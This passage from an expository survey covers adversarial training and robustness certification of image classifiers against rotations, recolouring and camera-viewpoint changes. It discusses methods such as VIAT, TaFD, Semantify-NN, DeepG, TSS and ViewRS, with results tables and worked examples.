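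Brown and colleagues built a deliberately worthless defence. It adds a little random noise to each image and outputs 0 or 1 for each label instead of probabilities. The noise keeps moving the border between labels, so the boundary attack cannot follow it. The rounded outputs stay the same when the image changes slightly, so SPSA estimates a gradient of zero. Both attacks fail completely, though the underlying model is no better. A grid search over rotations and shifts still works, because it only tries each combination and checks the label.

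Success against the model used to build an attack is a different result from success against other models. PI-FGSM images that Pan and colleagues built on MLP-Mixer-B fooled that model every time but fooled the others only about a quarter of the time. A fair transfer success rate counts only the images that the new model classified correctly before the attack. ConvNeXt, for example, misclassified 6.7% of the attacked images, but it had already misclassified 3% of the unaltered photographs.

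Results for several allowed ranges show how quickly the classifier fails as the attacker gets more freedom. Judges should see pictures from the extremes of each range, because a search for the worst case often ends there.

If a renderer or generator made the images, some of the error may come from that program rather than from the attack. The classifier should therefore first label ordinary renderings correctly. For edited photographs, it should correctly label versions that the generator has redrawn without any intended change. The last check is to recreate the attack in front of a camera, as Dong and colleagues did for ViewFool, and to film random settings for comparison.

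### What to report

- The transformation, and the allowed range of every parameter.
- The number of test images, how many the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and how many of those have only one correct label.
- Each search method with its number of queries, the result for all methods combined, and the result of random search with the same number of queries.
- Separate success rates for white-box, black-box and transfer attacks.
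- The number of judges per image, the exact question and answer options, the rule for combining answers, and the results for unaltered images.
- The success rate before and after removing the images that judges rejected.
- Automatic quality scores as additional information, with a note of any that the attack itself optimised.
- For rendered or generated images, the results for unattacked renderings and for real photographs.

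## Training and certifying classifiers against these attacks

A developer who knows which rotations, colours or camera angles fool a classifier can train it on images with those changes. This usually removes many of the errors found by known search methods, but a better search may find others. In certification, however, the developer proves that no change within a chosen range alters the classifier's answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

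### A search inside every training step

Adversarial training over the transformation parameters θ is a min-max problem. With w for the classifier's weights, the developer has to

minimise over w the average, over all training images, of max L(F_w(T(x; θ)), y) over θ in Θ

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the earlier sections. The outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice the program alternates between them.

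1. Take a batch of training images.
2. For each image, search Θ for the setting that gives the highest loss.
3. Hold that setting fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.
4. Go on to the next batch and search again, because the weights have changed and the old worst setting may no longer be the worst.

Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the inner maximum equals the gradient at the worst setting. If the search stops at a milder setting, the classifier trains on images that are too easy.

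Step 2 takes a lot of computation. Running the grid of 775 rotations and shifts on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes almost 39 million runs of the classifier per pass. Attacks that redraw the picture take even more. The relighting search of Liu, Ruan and colleagues uses up to 4,000 relit versions of one photograph, so one pass over a million photographs could require four billion runs. Defenders therefore use weaker searches, such as taking the worst of ten random settings, or reuse the results of earlier searches.

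### Penalising inconsistent answers

Yang and colleagues got more out of a weak search by changing what the classifier learns from it. Write x′ for the altered copy that the search has chosen. Their training loss is

L(F(x′), y) + λ · D(F(x′), F(x))

D measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the altered copy are from those for the original, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The best-performing choice for D was usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p′ · ln(p′/p) over all labels, where p is a label's probability on the original and p′ its probability on the altered copy. Suppose the classifier sees a picture of a truck and gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 and "car" 0.1 on the original, but 0.6 and 0.4 on a rotated copy. It labels both images correctly, yet the penalty is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

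The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, with the grid of 775 settings as the attack.

| Training | Unaltered | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| One random rotation and shift per image | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| The same, with the penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| The same, with the penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Five gradient steps, with a penalty | 90.0% | 78.9% |

Training on one random copy with the penalty did slightly better under attack than training on the worst of ten without it, and needed far less computation. Raising the number of random tries from ten to twenty about tripled the time and helped little. The last row is surprising because gradient search is a poor way to attack a classifier with rotations. Training may depend more on having many fairly hard images than on finding the worst one.

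Yang and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ by accuracy under the grid attack on the test images, so their reported accuracies with the penalty are too high. The bias is probably small, because they found that a wide range of λ values beat training without the penalty.

The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, but did not lower it on photographed house numbers. On the house numbers, ordinary training gave 95.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 18.9% under the grid attack, while worst-of-ten training with the penalty gave 96.1% and 92.7%.

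This result is consistent with a theorem by Yang and colleagues. If every allowed version of an image has the same label, the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough, then the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. House numbers appear at many angles in ordinary photographs, so learning to ignore the angle also helps on the ordinary test. Most CIFAR-10 objects are upright, and the data are limited, so the theorem gives less assurance for that dataset.

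### Training against camera positions

The inner search takes the most compute when each candidate image must come from a 3D reconstruction. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the search practical with a faster attack, GMVFool, and builds a training method, VIAT, on it. An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds a robustness certificate and tests on vision-language models.

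ViewFool uses one bell curve over the six camera parameters to describe the viewpoints from which an object fools a classifier. That curve tends to settle on a single region, but a sofa, for example, may fool a classifier both from above and from behind. A classifier that trains only on one region can learn to handle it and still fail in the others. GMVFool uses a mixture of K bell curves, each with its own centre, spread and weight. It draws a viewpoint by picking a curve with probability equal to its weight and sampling from it. GMVFool uses the same search gradients as ViewFool but adjusts the weights as well as the curves, so curves that are unnecessary for an object shrink or merge.

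Views from a mixture of five curves fooled ResNet-50 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for ViewFool. The entropy of the distribution rose from −10.1 to −0.7, which means roughly five times as much spread in each of the six parameters if the entropy is in natural logarithms.

On one graphics card, ViewFool took eight hours per object and GMVFool three minutes. Much of the speedup comes from Instant-NGP, a fast form of neural radiance field. For a training set of 900 objects, one round of the inner search would take 300 days with ViewFool and 45 hours with GMVFool. Repeating the full GMVFool search for each of the 60 training passes would still be slow, so Ruan and colleagues took two shortcuts.

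- After a first round of 50 search steps for every object, each pass updates only one randomly chosen object per class, for ten steps. With 100 classes, that is 1,000 object-steps, against 45,000 in the first round.
- For each training image, the program uses the object's own distribution half of the time, and otherwise that of another object in the same class. Ruan and colleagues had noticed that different sofas have similar bad views. Sharing also counteracts a tendency of the distributions to narrow as training goes on.

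IM3D is a collection of 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes. One object per class was kept out of training. Each adversarial view went into training together with 32 ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs from the 100 classes and on GMVFool's views.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, GMVFool | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, GMVFool |
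|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus the usual views of the objects | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The mixture's advantage over ViewFool was only about one percentage point here, but it was larger on ViewFool's own views, where ResNet-50 reached 59.8% with the mixture and 55.1% with ViewFool. Random views alone gave the vision transformer more than two-thirds of the gain.

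The classifiers also improved on objects they had not trained on, whereas the retraining by Alcorn and colleagues had generalized only weakly to new objects. Ruan and colleagues trained on nine objects per class, which probably helped.

The gains were smaller on photographs from other sources. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 28.2% to 39.0% on ImageNet-V and from 57.4% to 65.9% on MIRO, another set of objects seen from many sides. The gain was between 0.7 and 1.5 points on five other collections, including ObjectNet, which contains real objects in odd poses. On videos of five kinds of everyday objects, the gain averaged 2.3 points.

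Ruan and colleagues also used GMVFool to make ImageNet-V+, which holds about 100,000 views computed against ViT-B/16. None of 40 standard classifiers exceeded 29.4% accuracy on it. The accuracy of vision-language models varied widely. The largest BLIP-2 model got 57.9% on ImageNet-V+, while CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder got 2.5%, down from 65.1% on ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet-V+, ordinary training | ImageNet-V+, VIAT |
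|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.7% | 31.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 11.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.8% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 24.0% | 79.3% |

The figures in the last column may be too high because ImageNet-V+ shows the same 1,000 objects as IM3D, and VIAT trains on 900 of them. Ruan and colleagues do not mention excluding those 900 from the test. For the vision transformer, the 83.1% on objects outside the training set is better evidence, although that test covers only one such object per class.

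### Several kinds of attack at once

Images given to a deployed classifier may be noisy, recoloured or warped, so developers often train on all three kinds of change together. Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments suggested that this is difficult, and Xie, He and Fang (2026) later gave a reason in *TaFD*, at least for small changes.

The longer the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image, the faster pixel noise can raise the loss, so robustness to noise requires a short g. The classifier must still react to whatever separates the classes. Xie and colleagues express this as g · u ≥ C, where u is a direction and C is the minimum reaction. The shortest possible g then has length C/‖u‖. For the classifier to ignore colour changes as well, g must be at right angles to every direction in which a colour change moves the image. Its length is then at least C divided by the distance from u to the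 space spanned by those colour directions, which is more than C/‖u‖ whenever u partly overlaps that space.

For example, suppose an image has two values, u = (3, 4), C is 10, and a colour change moves only the first value. Without the colour condition, the shortest g is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 but still reacts to colour at a rate of 1.2. With the condition, g must be (0, 2.5), which has length 2.5 and makes the classifier 25% more sensitive to noise.

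TaFD is designed to avoid the compromise by using different parts of the network for different attacks. A Fourier transform separates the slow variations in an image from the rapid ones. Recolouring mostly changes the slow variations, while pixel noise changes the rapid ones. During training, TaFD sorts the known attacks into six groups according to which variations they change. A small classifier learns to predict each image's group and sends it through filters reserved for that group.

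The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. "Colour curves" refers to the Adversarial Colour Enhancement attack. The average covers two pixel-norm attacks and five colour attacks.

| Defence | Unaltered | Noise, maximum norm | Colour curves | Hue and saturation | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all attacks | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| RAMP, designed for several pixel norms | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
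| MNG, which learns to generate noise | 71.7% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

When Xie and colleagues removed the sorting and used one set of filters for everything, the average fell to 26.0%. TaFD also had the best average in most of their other tests, but on small ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-34 it averaged 12.2%, second to MNG's 14.1%.

The average overstates the robustness of every defence in the table, because an attacker will choose the most effective attack. Accuracy under attack therefore cannot exceed the lowest figure in a row, which for TaFD is 13.6%. On CIFAR-10 the average is 60.2% and the lowest figure is 34.4%. Xie and colleagues ran 100 steps for the pixel-norm attacks but kept the short training-time settings for the colour attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi had found that a longer search can more than halve the remaining accuracy.

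An obvious way to attack TaFD is to fool the part that sorts the images. Xie and colleagues tried this by adding a second goal to the attacker's loss. For two of the seven attacks, the sorting became almost always wrong, yet accuracy did not fall. They suggest that noise becomes less effective when it is reshaped to look like another attack, and that the two goals interfere with each other. If the goals do interfere, a search with fewer conflicts might do better. They also tested each attack separately, so their results don't cover images with both noise and recolouring, which fit no single group.

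### Changes that the training left out

Xie and colleagues' comparison mostly uses attacks that most of the defences were trained on. Protection against unanticipated changes would be more valuable, and researchers have tried to achieve it by widening the inner search.

Robey and colleagues train classifiers against learned models of variation. A generator first learns from example photographs how a scene changes when, for instance, it snows. The generator's controls then take the place of θ in the min-max problem, so the developer needs no formula for snow. But the classifier trains only on variations that the generator can produce, and training with a generator that has learned snow gives no reason to expect robustness to a low camera position.

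Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed as a defence against unseen attacks, drops the list of transformations. Its inner search may use any image x* whose LPIPS distance from the original is within a budget:

maximise L(F(x*), y) over all x* with LPIPS(x, x*) ≤ budget

The set of images within a small LPIPS distance of the original includes mild recolourings, slight warps and faint noise, so training against it could plausibly protect a classifier from several such changes at once without specifying each one. The set excludes new camera angles because their LPIPS distance is too large. The search for adversarial images may also find one that LPIPS wrongly rates as close to the original, and the classifier then learns a wrong label.

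Xie and colleagues did not test either method, but their comparison includes PUAT, which trains on images from its own generator instead of on the seven attacks. This is the closest their study comes to testing on unseen changes. On CIFAR-10, PUAT's accuracy was 25.5% under maximum-norm noise and 54.3% under Euclidean noise, but only 1.2% under colour curves, 3.5% under hue and saturation shifts, and 3.6% under flows. This is one method on small images, but it suggests that a generator's variety may not cover the changes an attacker will choose.

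### Bounding the output over a whole range

A certificate has to cover the settings between grid points, however fine the grid. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of an attacker who tries a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees. A classifier that is right at 30 and 30.00009 degrees could still be wrong at an angle between them.

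Shifts by whole pixels are an exception. There are finitely many of them, so testing them all is a proof. The test of vision transformers with 169 whole-pixel shifts therefore certified the surviving images against those shifts.

For continuous parameters, Mohapatra and colleagues' method, Semantify-NN, writes the transformation as extra layers at the front of the network. The enlarged network takes the parameter as its input, for example a brightness shift, and existing tools that bound a network's output over a range of inputs can then analyse it. Those tools need layers made of simple functions such as ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A hue shift can take this form. With the colour wheel running from 0 to 6 and R(z) for ReLU, the red part of a fully saturated colour at hue h is

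1 − R(h − 1) + R(h − 2) + R(h − 4) − R(h − 5)

This is 1 at hue 0 (red), 0.5 at hue 1.5, and 0 between hues 2 and 4, where the colour contains no red.

The extra layers matter because they encode that the pixels change together. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.6, and the correct label's margin over its rival is 5 · (x₂ − x₁) − 1.5 = 0.5. Brightening or darkening the image by up to 0.1 leaves x₂ − x₁ unchanged, so the margin stays at 0.5 and the proof succeeds. A tool that only limits each pixel's change to 0.1 must also consider x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.5, where the margin is −0.5. The proof then fails, although no such brightness change fools the classifier.

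Mohapatra and colleagues report that their method certified ranges 100 to 1,000 times as wide as those from the pixel-by-pixel approach. The bounds get looser as the range grows, so they also split the range into pieces and certified each one separately, which widened the certified range by a further 100% to 300%. Their networks classified handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs, and were small by current standards.

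DeepG, a method from the same period, covers rotation, scaling and shearing as well as brightness and contrast. For each pixel, it seeks two linear functions of the transformation parameters that bound the pixel's value from above and below over the whole parameter range. It uses a linear program to fit candidate functions to sampled settings, then adjusts them to account for the settings between samples. An ordinary verification tool uses these bounds to check the network. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report in *TSS* that earlier methods with guarantees for such transformations could not rigorously certify networks for images of ImageNet's size.

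### Smoothing over the parameter

Smoothing applies random settings of the transformation to an image, such as random brightness changes, and takes a vote over an ordinary classifier's predictions. It doesn't require analysing the network.

1. Draw a random shift c from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Add c to every value in the image and run the classifier.
3. Repeat many times and return the label that the classifier gives most often.

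The proof relies on brightness shifts adding up. If an attacker has already brightened the image by α, the total shifts are α + c, which follow the same bell curve moved by α. Suppose σ = 0.2 and the correct label wins 90% of the votes on the original image. The attacker's best case is that all the errors lie on one side, so that the classifier is right for shifts below 1.28σ, where a normal variable falls with probability 0.9, and wrong above it. As α grows, the curve moves towards the shifts that the classifier gets wrong, and the correct label loses its majority only when α reaches 1.28σ, or about 0.256.

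In general, with p_A for the winner's share of the votes, p_B for the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns a probability into a number of standard deviations,

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.2, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.1 · (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.256 again. No brightness shift of up to 0.256 in either direction can change the vote. That is about 65 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or 16 times the usual ImageNet budget for pixel noise.

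Raising σ may not widen the radius, because the classifier must also handle stronger shifts. If σ = 0.4 cut the winner's share to 0.7 and the runner-up had the remaining 0.3, the radius would be only 0.21. Li and colleagues therefore train the classifier to give consistent predictions on the transformed images before they certify it. Yang and colleagues' penalty has the same aim.

The vote shares are estimates. If 900 of 1,000 votes go to the correct label, a cautious estimate with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being too high is about 0.87, and the radius falls to about 0.23. A smoothing certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and each one takes thousands of runs of the classifier. The proof also assumes that no pixel value is capped at 0 or 1. If the program caps values at 1, brightening a value of 0.9 by 0.2 and then darkening it by 0.2 gives 0.8 instead of 0.9.

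### Why rotation is harder

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another setting. Brightness changes are resolvable, and so is Gaussian blur, because the variances of the two blurs add. Blur cannot be negative, so a normal distribution centred on zero is a poor choice for sampling the amount of blur, and they found that an exponential distribution gives better certificates.

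The argument for brightness does not carry over to rotation, because rotating an image requires interpolation, which blurs it. For example, shifting the pixel row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right by averaging neighbours gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it half a pixel back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 instead of the original row. Similarly, rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 is not quite the same as rotating it by 15. The vote on the attacker's picture is therefore taken over images that never occur in the vote on the original.

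Li and colleagues call rotation and scaling differentially resolvable. For rotation, their method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), samples many angles across the range and treats the difference between an image rotated by any other angle and the nearest sample as a small pixel change. It guarantees a limit on that change by bounding how fast the rotated image can change with the angle.

Suppose, for example, that the Euclidean distance between two rotated versions of an image grows by at most 20 per degree. With samples every 0.01 degrees, every angle is within 0.005 degrees of a sample, so the image rotated to that angle is within a distance of 0.1 of a sampled image. If smoothing with pixel noise certifies the correct label within a distance of 0.5 around each sampled image, the certified regions cover every angle in between. A range of 30 degrees either way needs 6,001 samples,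 each with its own vote, so Li and colleagues developed a sampling scheme to reduce the work.

TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images against every rotation of up to 30 degrees, which Li and colleagues believe was the first non-trivial certificate of this kind on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network kept 44.98% accuracy when they tried a grid of rotations in the same range. The networks differ, and the grid figure is an upper bound on accuracy against all rotations in the range, because a better search could find more errors, while the certified figure is a lower bound, because a better proof could certify more images for the same classifier. Both results predate 2022, so they are a better guide to the methods than to current models.

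### A certificate for camera positions

ViewRS, the certificate in Ruan and colleagues' extended paper, applies smoothing to the six camera parameters. It renders the object from slightly different viewpoints, classifies each image, and takes a vote. Interpolation is not a problem because the program renders every view from the 3D reconstruction instead of transforming an existing image.

Ruan and colleagues started from a natural view of each test object and used noise of size 0.1, with each parameter scaled to run from −1 to 1. The table gives the average radius and the certified accuracy, which is probably the share of test objects labelled correctly with a radius above zero.

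| Network | Radius, ordinary | Radius, VIAT | Certified, ordinary | Certified, VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 41% | 77% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.085 | 0.131 | 29% | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.167 | 0.201 | 78% | 94% |
| Swin-B | 0.184 | 0.193 | 85% | 90% |

A radius of 0.1 allows the camera to move 18 degrees around the object, 7 degrees up or down, or 3 degrees in the plane of the picture, if it makes only one of these moves. If all six parameters change equally, the limit on each is smaller by a factor of √6, so the 18 degrees become about 7. With 1,000 votes per object, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.25, so the best networks are already near the largest radius the test can give.

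These certificates cover a small neighbourhood of an easy view, while GMVFool searches the full circle. A network can therefore have a certified accuracy of 78% and still label only 29% of adversarial views correctly. ViewRS also needs a 3D reconstruction of the object to render the nearby views used in its vote. A car with a single picture of an unfamiliar object cannot render those views, so the certificate applies to the classifier and reconstruction together, not to the classifier that would run in the car.

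### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers the image changes that a formula produces over a given range, and real changes may not match the formula. For example, the scattering model of fog suits smoothing because, with a fixed colour of atmospheric light, adding fog of density β₁ and then fog of density β₂ is exactly the same as adding fog of density β₁ + β₂. A developer who knew the distance to every point in a scene could probably certify a classifier against all densities up to some limit. But real fog drifts in patches and glows around headlights, so the certified classifier could fail in it without contradicting the proof.

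A certificate for rotations within the image plane does not cover a change in camera position. Separate certificates for brightness and rotation do not cover an image that is both darker and rotated. That requires a proof that treats the two changes together, as TSS does for some combinations. The newest defences may have no certificate at all. For example, Xie and colleagues list one for TaFD as future work.

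A proof guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same across the allowed range of changes. If that range includes images that people label differently, the certified answer is wrong for those images, as happened with the certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested.
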